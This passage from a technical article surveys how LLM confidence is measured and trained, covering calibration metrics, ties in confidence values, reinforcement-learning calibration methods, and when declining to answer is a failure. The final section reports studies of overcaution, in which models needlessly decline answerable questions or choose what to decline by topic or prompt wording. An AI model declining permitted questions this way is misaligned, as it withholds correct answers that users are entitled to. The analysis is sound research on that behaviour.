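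These areas depend on the order of the confidences and on the model's accuracy. If a model states the same confidence for every answer, a user can only drop answers at random, and the expected risk is the overall error rate at every coverage. The error rate is therefore the baseline for an uninformative confidence, as p(1 − p) is for the Brier score. Wu and colleagues report the area under the risk-coverage curve for twelve models on SimpleQA. The area was 0.76 for GPT-4o, whose error rate was 0.79, and 0.91 for Phi-4, whose error rate was 0.92. Both models' confidences were barely more useful for choosing answers than a random draw. GPT-oss-120b did better, with an area of 0.77 and an error rate of 0.88.

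Ties in confidence cause an error in the calculation itself. If a model uses only a few confidence values, the curve has only a few real points, and the area depends on how one joins them. Model A from the previous section is right on 60 of 100 answers and always states 0.6. The user can keep every answer, for an accuracy of 0.6, or drop every answer, for an accuracy of 1 by convention. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 0.8. The line implies that the user can reach 80% accuracy by dropping half of the answers, which is impossible when they all have the same confidence. Stepwise joining keeps the accuracy at 0.6 until the next real point and gives an area of 0.6.

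The same thing happens to model B, which states 0.9 on its better 50 answers and 0.3 on the other 50. The straight line gives 0.85, the steps give 0.75, and dropping tied answers at random would give 0.81 on average. Straight lines therefore make an informative model look only slightly better than a useless one, 0.85 against 0.80. Steps score the informative model slightly too low, but they give the constant model its true value.

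The choice reversed rankings in the experiments of Merdjanovska and colleagues. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidences, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. The researchers compared five ways to get a confidence, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps |
|---|---|---|
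| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence for the two best guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average stated confidence over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Probability of the label's first word | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples ranks first when the points are joined with straight lines and last when they are joined with steps, because four samples can produce only a handful of different values. Random confidences score 0.652, so the method's lead was mostly an artefact. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement fell from first of four methods to last. The probability of the label almost never produces ties and scores 0.723 either way.

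Ties also limit a user's choice of threshold. On SST-2, dropping 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next threshold dropped 39.7% and gave 98.7%. A user who needed 98% therefore had to drop 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing the written number with an average over all the digits that the model might have written in each place, weighted by their probabilities. This produced at least 630 different values on every dataset, and reaching 98% on SST-2 then required dropping 28.1%. The average AUROC hardly changed, from 0.661 to 0.670. The method needs access to word probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't offer.

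### A score based on the user's decision

Wu and colleagues start from a user who gains 1 for acting on a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) for acting on a wrong one and gets 0 for ignoring the answer. This user should act when the answer's chance of being right is at least t, which is 0.8 for a user who loses 4 on a wrong answer. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the user's average payoff over all t from 0 to 1, assuming the user trusts the stated confidence c and acts whenever c is at least t.

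For a right answer, the users with t up to c each gain 1, so the average is c. For a wrong answer, the average is the integral of −t/(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is c + ln(1 − c). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p · c + (1 − p)(c + ln(1 − c)) = c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

The slope is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is zero only at c = p, so BAS is a proper score. Its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as c approaches 1. At c = 0.99, a wrong answer scores −3.6 and a right answer scores 0.99. Wu and colleagues capped the confidence at 0.9999 to keep the average finite.

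BAS detects overconfident errors that other measures can miss. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and area under the risk-coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26 because Llama assigned near-certain confidence to more of its wrong answers. The logarithmic score would also detect this, and the two scores were closely correlated in their data.

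A model can get a good BAS without separating right answers from wrong ones. If its confidence in every answer equals its accuracy p, it scores p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 91%. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, GPT-4o was right 91.3% of the time and had a BAS of 0.70, the same as if it had been 91.3% confident in every answer. DeepSeek-R1 was right 92.1% of the time and had a BAS of 0.76, against 0.72 for constant confidence, a difference only slightly larger than the margin of error of 0.03.

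The comparison is most revealing for recalibrated models. Wu and colleagues used five models' answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions to learn a mapping from stated confidence to actual success rate, then applied it to 1,000 other questions. The last column below gives the score of a constant confidence equal to the accuracy in their main results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | BAS before | BAS after | BAS of a constant |
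|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 0.89 | 0.04 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 0.64 | 0.06 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.68 | 0.02 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 0.84 | 0.02 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Recalibration removed nearly all of the ECE and raised heavily negative scores to roughly zero, but no model beat a constant by more than its margin of error. A model that knew which of its answers were right would get a score equal to its accuracy, which is 0.19 for Llama. The improvement consists almost entirely of learning that the models are usually wrong on SimpleQA. This is consistent with the finding that 50 graded answers worked about as well as 1,000 for GPT-oss-120b, since a single base rate takes few examples to estimate. Wu and colleagues' conclusion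 that recalibration can substantially improve reliability is true for a user who would otherwise have trusted the raw numbers.

### Splitting the score for twelve models

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) applied Murphy's split in *Beyond Confidence*. They gave twelve models with no special calibration training 38 tasks from eight domains, divided into a standard and a hard group. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as the effort it had spent. The researchers converted the ratings to probabilities and measured miscalibration and resolution. Results for five of the models are below.

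| Model | Standard: miscalibration | Standard: resolution | Hard: miscalibration | Hard: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.043 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.150 | 0.001 | 0.294 | 0.002 |

Gemini's stated confidence was uninformative on the standard tasks. Its miscalibration was among the lowest of the twelve models, but its resolution was zero to three decimals. Five of the twelve had a resolution of 0.001 or less on these tasks. When miscalibration is larger than resolution, a constant confidence equal to the base rate gets a better Brier score. Only GPT-5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet beat that constant on the standard tasks. No model did on the hard tasks, although Claude came within 0.001.

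The effort ratings often carried more information than confidence did. On the hard tasks, the resolution of Gemini's effort rating was 0.052, against 0.012 for its confidence. For Qwen3 30B Instruct, the figures were 0.055 and 0.000. So these models could report something about their chance of success that their confidence didn't reflect. However, Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled all eight domains, so part of the resolution may come from distinguishing kinds of task rather than individual answers.

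### Which figures expose which model

The last table compares four models on the same 100 questions. Each would get 60 right if it answered all of them. The constant model is A, which always states 0.6, and the informative model is B, which states 0.9 or 0.3. The overconfident model always states 0.95. The refusing model answers only the 50 questions on which B states 0.9, with the same answers and confidence as B. Its figures cover only those questions, except for BAS, where a declined question counts as 0.

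| Measure | Constant | Overconfident | Informative | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| BAS | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
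| Smallest set that exposes it | Accuracy, Brier score, AUROC | Accuracy, Brier score | Accuracy, Brier score | Coverage, accuracy |

The refusing model has the best Brier score and the smallest risk-coverage area, although it withholds 15 correct answers. On the questions it answers, it is a constant model with a higher base rate, and only its coverage distinguishes it from one that answers everything. Accuracy, Brier score, AUROC and coverage, reported separately for each dataset, are therefore enough to tell all four models apart. ECE is easy to add to a paper's results, but in this table it can't distinguish the constant, informative and refusing models from one another.

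## Why do trained models settle on a few confidence values?

A reward based on the Brier score favors models that separate right answers from wrong ones, yet models trained with it often give the same few confidence values for both. One reason is that an overconfident model can get more than half of the improvement in reward by correcting a single number. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, as models A and B did, and initially states a confidence of 0.95 every time.

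| Stated confidence | Brier score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 always | 0.3625 | |
| 0.80 always | 0.28 | 0.0825 |
| 0.60 always | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 or 0.3, as in model B | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Lowering the single confidence value only to 0.80 improves the average score nearly as much as learning to tell B's two groups apart. It is also easier to learn, because making 0.80 more likely on every question improves the average score. To reach the score in the last row, the model has to connect its stated confidence to something in its own reasoning.

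That explains why the single number moves first, but not why training stops there. A model that always states 0.60 could still gain another 0.09. Two 2026 papers offer explanations. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the confidence models state before training, and Fan and colleagues trace it to writing confidence as text.

### A narrow starting range

Wang and colleagues had three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) answer about 37,000 mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, a public training collection, ten times each. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers, and their confidence in wrong answers clustered on the same high values as their confidence in right ones.

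This matters because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. To see the effect, fix one point where the model is about to state its confidence in an answer whose chance of being right is p. The model can write any of the values c₁, c₂ and so on, with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. Each probability depends on a score η, called a logit, which training adjusts. The expected reward for writing cᵢ is

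uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)²

Let J be the average of these rewards, weighted by the probabilities. Raising one logit slightly makes its own value more likely and takes probability from all the others in proportion. Adding up those changes gives the slope that training follows:

∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

So the update for each value scales with how often the model already writes it. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and a model that almost always writes a high number:

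| Value | How often the model writes it | Excess Brier loss, (c − p)² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80% | 0.4225 | −0.022 |
| 0.85 | 19% | 0.3025 | +0.018 |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0 | +0.004 |

Training pushes the model toward 0.30, the best confidence value, less than a quarter as strongly as toward 0.85, although 0.85 is nearly as bad as 0.95. It therefore begins by moving probability from one high value to another, which lowers average confidence without separating right answers from wrong ones.

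Wang and colleagues prove in general that if the model writes one value with probability 1 − ε, the sizes of all the slopes add up to at most 2ε times the gap between the best and worst expected rewards. With ε at 1%, the total is at most 0.02 times that gap. Larger groups of answers help only a little. If 1% of the numbers the model writes are close to the truth, eight independent draws at the same point include such a number less than 8% of the time. Ordinary training draws only one number at each point, because each answer in a group has its own reasoning.

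The proof treats the logits at one point as free to move independently. A real network shares its weights across all questions, so an update on one question can change the confidence on others. The slope, though small, still points in the right direction and grows as the better value becomes more common. The argument therefore predicts that learning will be slow, not that it will stall permanently. Wang and colleagues reply that the confidence number stayed almost as predictable throughout their 160-step runs as it was at the start.

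Their experiments fit this account. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, and also tested two other methods, CoCA and DCPO. Over the three runs, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Each group of eight answers contained, on average, fewer than 5.3 different confidence values.

The trained model's confidence also changed too little with problem difficulty. RLCR's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of quantitative problems, than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

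### Why the test results look better

The same paper's main results seem to contradict the training curves, because RLCR's confidence was informative by both AUROC and Brier score. On eight mathematics test sets, the RLCR model had an average AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the untrained model. Its average Brier score was 0.144, while a constant confidence equal to its accuracy on each set would score about 0.194.

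The two results probably come from different kinds of answers. RLCR training discarded every question whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, and those are the questions on which high or low confidence is easiest to justify. The model gets the remaining questions right only some of the time, so a good AUROC on them depends more on spotting which attempt failed. The test sets keep every question, so a model can raise its AUROC just by recognising which questions are hard.

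The size of the gain varies a lot between test sets, as this explanation would allow:

| Test set | Untrained model's AUROC | RLCR's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| MATH-500 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| MinervaMath | 0.61 | 0.62 |

AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and each model answered every problem 32 times, so confidence that varies only between questions can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well there. On MinervaMath, RLCR's confidence barely separated them. RLCR can therefore produce informative confidence from a narrow initial range, but it does so unevenly, and its failure on MinervaMath is not visible in its average AUROC.

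### Widening the range before training

Wang and colleagues propose a preparatory stage, CalibSFT, which uses supervised fine-tuning: the model learns to reproduce example responses. It has four steps:

1. The untrained model answers each training question 50 times, and a program grades the answers.
2. Each response keeps its reasoning and answer but gets a new confidence, halfway between the question's success rate and that response's correctness label. If the model solves a question 30 times out of 50, right answers get 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3.
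3. Because 61% of these new numbers are exactly 0 or 1, the researchers draw the same number of responses for each value. This leaves 349 examples of each of 100 values.
4. The model trains on these examples for 180 steps. It learns the confidence number from every response, but it learns the reasoning and answer only from correct ones, so that it doesn't imitate mistakes.

Reinforcement learning then uses its usual reward. The table shows results for five such methods on Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT. ReDoubt is the method of Bani-Harouni and colleagues. CoCA has the model state its confidence before answering, DCPO scores the answer and the confidence separately, and C3RL uses whole numbers from 0 to 9. The Brier scores are averages over eight datasets outside mathematics, including trivia and reading comprehension.

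| Method | AUROC, mathematics | With CalibSFT | Brier score, other datasets | With CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.311 | 0.232 |
| ReDoubt | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.251 | 0.224 |
| CoCA | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.267 | 0.229 |
| DCPO | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.329 | 0.217 |
| C3RL | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.455 | 0.239 |

The models answered about 44% of the questions outside mathematics correctly. Reporting a constant confidence of 0.44 on all eight datasets would give an average Brier score of about 0.246. All five methods do worse than that without CalibSFT and better with it. Reporting a separate constant for each dataset, equal to the model's accuracy there, would give about 0.206, and all five methods do worse than that even with CalibSFT. The confidence is still informative, since four of the five methods have an average AUROC between 0.71 and 0.74 on these datasets, but it is badly scaled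 for questions unlike the training problems.

Most of these results come from one training run per method, but Wang and colleagues repeated RLCR and DCPO with three random seeds, and the differences were much larger than the variation between runs. RLCR's AUROC on mathematics was 0.821 ± 0.004 without CalibSFT and 0.863 ± 0.002 with it. They also tested RLCR on Gemma4-E2B, where the average AUROC over six datasets rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and the ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.12.

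The gain is large enough to matter to a user. The researchers used half of the questions to choose a confidence threshold that would, with 95% probability, keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. For a 10% limit on mathematics, the threshold accepted 31% of the RLCR model's answers without CalibSFT and 63% with it. For a 20% limit on the other datasets, it accepted no answers from any of the five methods without CalibSFT and between 17% and 23% with it.

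On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, ECE was misleading in the same way as on CommonsenseQA. The DCPO model was right 83% of the time and its confidence clustered around 83%, so its ECE was 0.02 even though its AUROC was only 0.59. With CalibSFT, the AUROC rose to 0.76, but the ECE rose to 0.14 and the Brier score worsened from 0.133 to 0.165.

It is less clear whether CalibSFT works for the reason its designers give. It trains the model to use a wider range of confidence values, but also to give wrong answers lower confidence, so it teaches discrimination directly. The fine-tuned model already had an AUROC of 0.80 on mathematics before any reinforcement learning. Without the balancing step, about three quarters of the model's confidences fell at the extremes, but its AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.82. This comparison covers only the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether a wider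 range helps during reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would train the model to use a wide range of numbers unrelated to whether its answers are correct.

The comparison is also uneven in compute. Sampling 50 answers per question took about 147 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of RLCR take 127. With the same total compute, RLCR alone could have trained for more than twice as long, which should help according to the gradient argument. Sampling ten answers per question instead takes about 32 GPU-hours, and in a smaller experiment the fine-tuned model did about as well.

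### The cost of writing the number as text

Fan and colleagues argue that the trouble starts with how the model reports its confidence. It picks the number at random from its own probabilities, one piece of text at a time. Suppose that after some particular reasoning the number has mean m and variance v, and that t is the value that training compares it with. The expected squared error is

E[(c − t)²] = (m − t)² + v

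Under squared-error loss, random variation in a model's stated confidence adds its variance to the expected loss. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half has an average confidence of 0.7, but its expected loss is 0.04 higher than that of a model that always writes 0.7.

A model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number after the same reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs varied numbers to find better ones, but the Brier reward penalises that variety. The reward is therefore part of the reason the confidence numbers in Wang and colleagues' training runs are predictable.

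Fan and colleagues observe that models settle on a few numbers overall, but they don't derive this result. The argument doesn't prove that a model must write the same number after different reasoning, because a model that always wrote 0.9 after one solution and always wrote 0.3 after another would incur no variance penalty.

The number of effective levels measures how concentrated a model's confidence values are. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each value. A model that writes 0.95 for half of its answers, 0.9 for 30% and 0.8 for 20% has 1 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6 effective levels. Qwen3-8B had fewer than ten after training on correctness alone, after RLCR and after DCPO. The untrained model already showed the same clustering.

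Shared confidence values also lower AUROC by creating ties. In model B, 750 of the 2,400 pairs of right and wrong answers are tied. If finer values ordered every tied pair correctly, B's AUROC would rise from 0.81 to 0.97.

How much a real model could recover depends on whether it has more information than its written number shows. Fan and colleagues checked this without any retraining. They replaced the number that each model wrote with an average over the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The results are for seven mathematics test sets, averaged over three seeds:

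| Training | AUROC, written number | AUROC, digit average | Brier score, written number | Brier score, digit average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.765 | 0.453 | 0.424 |
| Correctness only | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.198 | 0.191 |

The model trained on correctness alone gains the most from averaging among the trained models, nearly 0.09 in AUROC. Its digit probabilities ranked answers as well as those of the models with a calibration reward, so they contained useful information about its mistakes, and writing a single number discarded much of it. However, Merdjanovska and colleagues saw almost no change in AUROC when they tried the same kind of averaging on text classification. The Brier scores barely change for any trained model, so averaging can improve how the confidences rank answers without correcting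 their level.

The second problem is that training learns little from a single reward. If a model writes 0.95 and the answer is wrong, it gets a reward of −0.9025, which doesn't show that 0.6 would have been better. Training can discover that only if the model writes 0.6 another time and gets a higher reward. If the confidence were a smooth function of the network's weights, training could compute the slope of the loss and lower the confidence directly.

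### Reading the confidence from two tokens

The method that Fan and colleagues built on this idea is CREDO. They add two special tokens to the model's vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. The model writes its answer, then a short analysis of what might be wrong with it, and then reaches a slot for its confidence. At that point the program reads the probabilities of the two tokens and computes

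c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

In CREDO, the confidence c can take any value between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on which token the model writes. Training adjusts c by regression, using squared error against a target that mixes the answer's label with the success rate of its group. The usual reinforcement learning still trains the answer and the analysis. CREDO also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the stated confidence, on the theory that the model learns more from them.

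The results below are for Qwen3-8B, trained on 9,500 DeepScaleR problems with three seeds. The constant is p(1 − p), calculated for each of the seven mathematics test sets and then averaged.

| Method | Accuracy | Constant | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 70.6% | 0.175 | 0.204 | 0.775 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.178 | 0.171 | 0.831 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.172 | 0.198 | 0.848 |
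| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.161 | 0.086 | 0.933 |

RLCR barely beats the constant baseline and DCPO does worse, even though both rank answers well. CREDO's Brier score is about half the constant's. The differences were smaller on programming problems, where CREDO scored 0.127 and RLCR 0.146, while the constant scored about 0.212 in each case. Written confidence can therefore be quite informative on those problems.

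CREDO's advantage also carried over to mathematics when it was trained only on programming problems. Its Brier score was 0.142, compared with 0.186 for RLCR and about 0.19 for a constant confidence on each set. In single-seed runs on mathematics, it also beat the other methods with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

Finer-grained confidence values gave users more thresholds to choose from. On mathematics, CREDO had 372, while the trained baselines had between 15 and 22. Among the most confident half of answers, 98.6% of CREDO's were right, compared with 95.2% of RLCR's. Fan and colleagues drew straight lines between the points on their accuracy curves, which slightly favours models with many ties, so the true gap is probably a little larger.

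To find out which part of the method matters, they changed the two-token output and the direct training separately. These are mathematics results from a single seed:

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.088 | 0.933 |
| Two tokens, trained only through the reward | 69.5% | 0.252 | 0.869 |
| Digit average, trained by regression | 67.6% | 0.218 | 0.671 |
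| Correctness-only training with a separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.111 | 0.902 |

Confidence read from two tokens ranks answers well even without regression, but its overall level is so far off that a constant confidence would score better. Regression on the digit average ranks answers worst, so a continuous value and a direct gradient are not enough by themselves. Fan and colleagues think the digits give a weaker training signal than a dedicated pair of tokens.

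In the last row, the researchers trained the model on correctness alone and added a small separate predictor of whether each answer was right. The predictor's confidence was far more informative than the confidence the RLCR and DCPO models wrote, and the calibration loss was not used to train the answers. Most of CREDO's advantage in confidence therefore seems to come from training a dedicated output directly on correctness labels.

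Weighting surprising answers mainly affects accuracy. Without it, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on mathematics and from 61.4% to 57.2% on programming problems. Results varied by one to two points between seeds, so one run per version is enough to support the larger gaps in these comparisons but not the small ones.

### Can text confidence be good enough?

Fan and colleagues say that "redesigning the reward cannot remove" the two costs they identify. Wang and colleagues keep the reward and the written confidence number, change only the starting point, and get large improvements with five methods. The two claims don't strictly contradict each other, since CalibSFT doesn't redesign the reward, but the papers disagree about whether confidence written as text can be good enough.

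The variance from writing confidence as text raises the Brier score only slightly in models that already write nearly the same number after the same reasoning. When Wang and colleagues also read confidence from the digit probabilities of their trained models, the Brier score of RLCR with CalibSFT on mathematics changed only from 0.1277 to 0.1275, and its AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.877. In Fan and colleagues' table, the Brier score of RLCR didn't change to three decimals.

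Clustering is not inevitable. The three most common values made up 68% of the RLCR model's confidences on mathematics without CalibSFT and 21% with it. The effective number of values rose from about 7 to 49. Wang and colleagues calculate that number from entropy, which never gives a smaller figure than Fan and colleagues' formula, but this difference can't explain a sevenfold rise.

The argument about direct training is stronger. CalibSFT improves the written number through supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a target for each confidence instead of leaving it to find one by chance. In that respect it resembles CREDO more than RLCR, since both CalibSFT and CREDO teach confidence directly from graded answers, CalibSFT before reinforcement learning and CREDO during it.

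Even so, some evidence suggests that a reward alone can change written confidence substantially. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR reward multiplied out. After training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence, and the rate of confident errors fell by more than a factor of ten. The model's internal activations suggested that it already had the relevant information before training and learned to express it better. But the model also became less confident in its correct answers. A model that always stated 0.4 would make no confident errors, so the fall in confident errors is weaker evidence of discrimination than a higher AUROC would be.

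Another approach rewards variety directly. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, then gives a bonus for a confidence in an underused bin and a penalty for one in a crowded bin. A second bonus, for distinct values, prevents a model from earning the first by repeating one number in each bin. These terms are meant to reduce clustering through the reward, which Fan and colleagues' claim might seem to rule out, but they leave the existing variance penalty in place. Random numbers would also earn the bonuses, so the method depends on its other reward terms to teach the model to give correct answers higher confidence.

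The result of direct training also depends on the choice of score. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trained the probabilities that Qwen3 models assign to possible answers after they finish their reasoning. One experiment kept the direct gradient but replaced the Brier score with a linear score, 2u − 1, where u is the probability on the correct answer. With two possible answers, maximizing this score is equivalent to minimizing the unsquared distance |c − z|, so it also rewards a model for overstating its confidence.

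The experiment supported this. The Brier score gave a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than the linear score in three of four combinations of model and task, and in each of those the result held for all three seeds. Accuracy did not differ. In the fourth combination, Qwen3-1.7B judging solutions to GSM8K problems, the Brier-trained probabilities also drifted to the extremes, and the logarithmic score worked better.

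A two-token readout trained with the Brier score can also be slow to leave an overconfident start, for much the same reason that sampled numbers are. The slope of the Brier score with respect to the difference between the two logits is 2(c − t)·c(1 − c), and the factor c(1 − c) shrinks towards zero as c approaches 0 or 1. The slope of the logarithmic score is c − t, without that factor. If the model gives a wrong answer a confidence of 0.99, the slope is about 0.02 under the Brier score and 0.99 under the logarithmic score.

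Neither paper tests its method against the other's, and comparing their published figures is risky even though both train Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR. On AIME 2024, the RLCR model of Wang and colleagues had a Brier score of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.94. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, RLCR scored 0.21 and 0.86 on the same 30 problems, at similar accuracy. The 0.08 difference in Brier score between the two RLCR models is larger than the improvement from CalibSFT on those problems, from 0.13 to 0.11. CREDO had a Brier score of 0.09, with somewhat higher accuracy. A fair comparison would train both CREDO and the combination of CalibSFT and RLCR from the same starting model, with the same recipe and computing budget, including the computation used to sample answers for CalibSFT.

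## When is declining or hedging on hard questions a failure?

Most of the models described so far answered every question. A model may also be allowed to decline, for example by writing "I don't know", or to qualify an answer with words such as "probably". Either can be a sensible response to doubt, but a model that declines or hedges whenever a question merely looks difficult will also make fewer errors.

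Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. These are the payoffs that BAS averages over all thresholds t. If an answer has a chance p of being correct, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p, the chance of success, is above t, so declining is right when p is below t. At t = 0 errors carry no penalty, so the model should always guess. At t = 0.8 the penalty for a wrong answer is 4, the same as for the strict user in the earlier payoff example.

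A model can decline too many questions, or it can decline the wrong ones. It declines too many if it turns down questions when its chance of answering correctly is above a threshold t, which depends on the stakes. It declines the wrong ones if it turns down some questions while answering others that it is less likely to get right, which no value of t justifies. This happens when the model declines based on a surface sign of difficulty, such as the topic, instead of its own chance of being right.

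### Two models with the same abstention rate

Suppose models E and F would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all, but each declines 50. E chooses which questions to decline by topic, while F declines the ones it is least likely to get right.

| | E, by topic | F, least likely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Declined questions it would have got right | 25 | 15 |
| Right answers given | 35 | 45 |
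| Wrong answers given | 15 | 5 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 70% | 90% |

Both have an abstention rate of 50%, so that figure can't tell them apart. Their total scores differ at every threshold:

| t | Cost of an error | Answer everything | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 46.7 | 30 | 43.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 4 | −100 | −25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −100 | 0 |

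At t = 0.25 both models would do better by answering everything, because even the questions F declines have a 30% chance of success. At t = 0.5 E gains nothing by declining, since it would have got half of those questions right. At t = 0.8 E does worse than a model that never answers, while F is still useful. Topic gives E some information, because its success rate is 50% on the topics it declines and 70% on the others, but it is a much cruder guide than the chance of success on each question.

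### Measuring needless declining

An early measure is the over-conservativeness score from *Alignment for Honesty* (2023). It measures the share of questions a model answered correctly before training that it declines afterwards. If E and F answered everything before training, E's score is 25/60, or 42%, and F's is 25%.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a threshold t that depends on the stakes. They require that a model gets more than a share t of the questions it answers right, and that it could have got less than a share t of the questions it declines right. F meets both conditions for any t between 0.3 and 0.9, but E does so only between 0.5 and 0.7.

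A model can meet these conditions and still decline the wrong questions. At t = 0.6 both E and F pass, but E scores 12.5 and F scores 37.5. To detect this difference, an evaluator has to compare models at the same coverage or measure how well the decision to decline ranks questions.

Both measures also need the model's answers to the questions it declined, so an evaluator has to ask those questions again without the option to decline. Some of the forced answers will be lucky guesses.

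*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports tests on logic problems with and without an "Unknown" option. On FLD, a set of multi-step deduction problems, GPT-5.4-nano got 61.9% right without the option and declined 69.4% of answerable problems with it. These figures add up to more than 100%, so the model must have declined at least 31% of the problems even though it got them right without the option.

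When the researchers asked models again about problems they had needlessly declined, this time without the option to decline, the models got about 66% right. The paper goes too far in treating this as evidence that declining is independent of what a model knows, because guessing between "true" and "false" is right half the time. Also, at t = 0.8, a model should decline a problem that it has a 66% chance of getting right.

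### What makes models decline

Prompt wording can change a model's abstention rate by tens of percentage points. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared prompts with different hints about a claim. With neutral evidence, Gemma declined 31.9 points less often after a confident earlier turn from the assistant than with no hint. An insisting user made gpt-oss decline 41.3 points more often and Qwen3.5 21.1 points more often. Nemotron almost never declined under any hint. But the insisting user asked the model to confirm the claim, and the grading rule counted saying it couldn't confirm the claim as declining, so part of the increase may come from the request rather than the pressure.

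Removing the correct answer from a question's options can have little effect on how often models decline. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on Arctic science questions, first with the correct answer among the options and then with a wrong one in its place. With the correct answer present, ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the time, the Claude models 36.1% to 48.5% and the Gemini models 6.0% to 6.4%. Removing it raised the rates by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models. However, a model that can't recognise the correct answer also can't notice that it is missing, so some of this declining may be reasonable.

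These results show that how often models decline is unstable, but not that they decline the wrong questions. A change of wording could make a model more cautious about everything without changing how it ranks the questions.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers asked models 1,000 four-option questions, then asked them again with an option not to answer. They predicted each decision to decline from the model's confidence and from rival explanations, including the question's difficulty (the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right), a measure of how easily the relevant knowledge could be retrieved, and a numerical summary of the question's topic and form. If confidence still predicts declining after accounting for these, the model isn't just reacting to the kind of question. The paper concludes that models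 do use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

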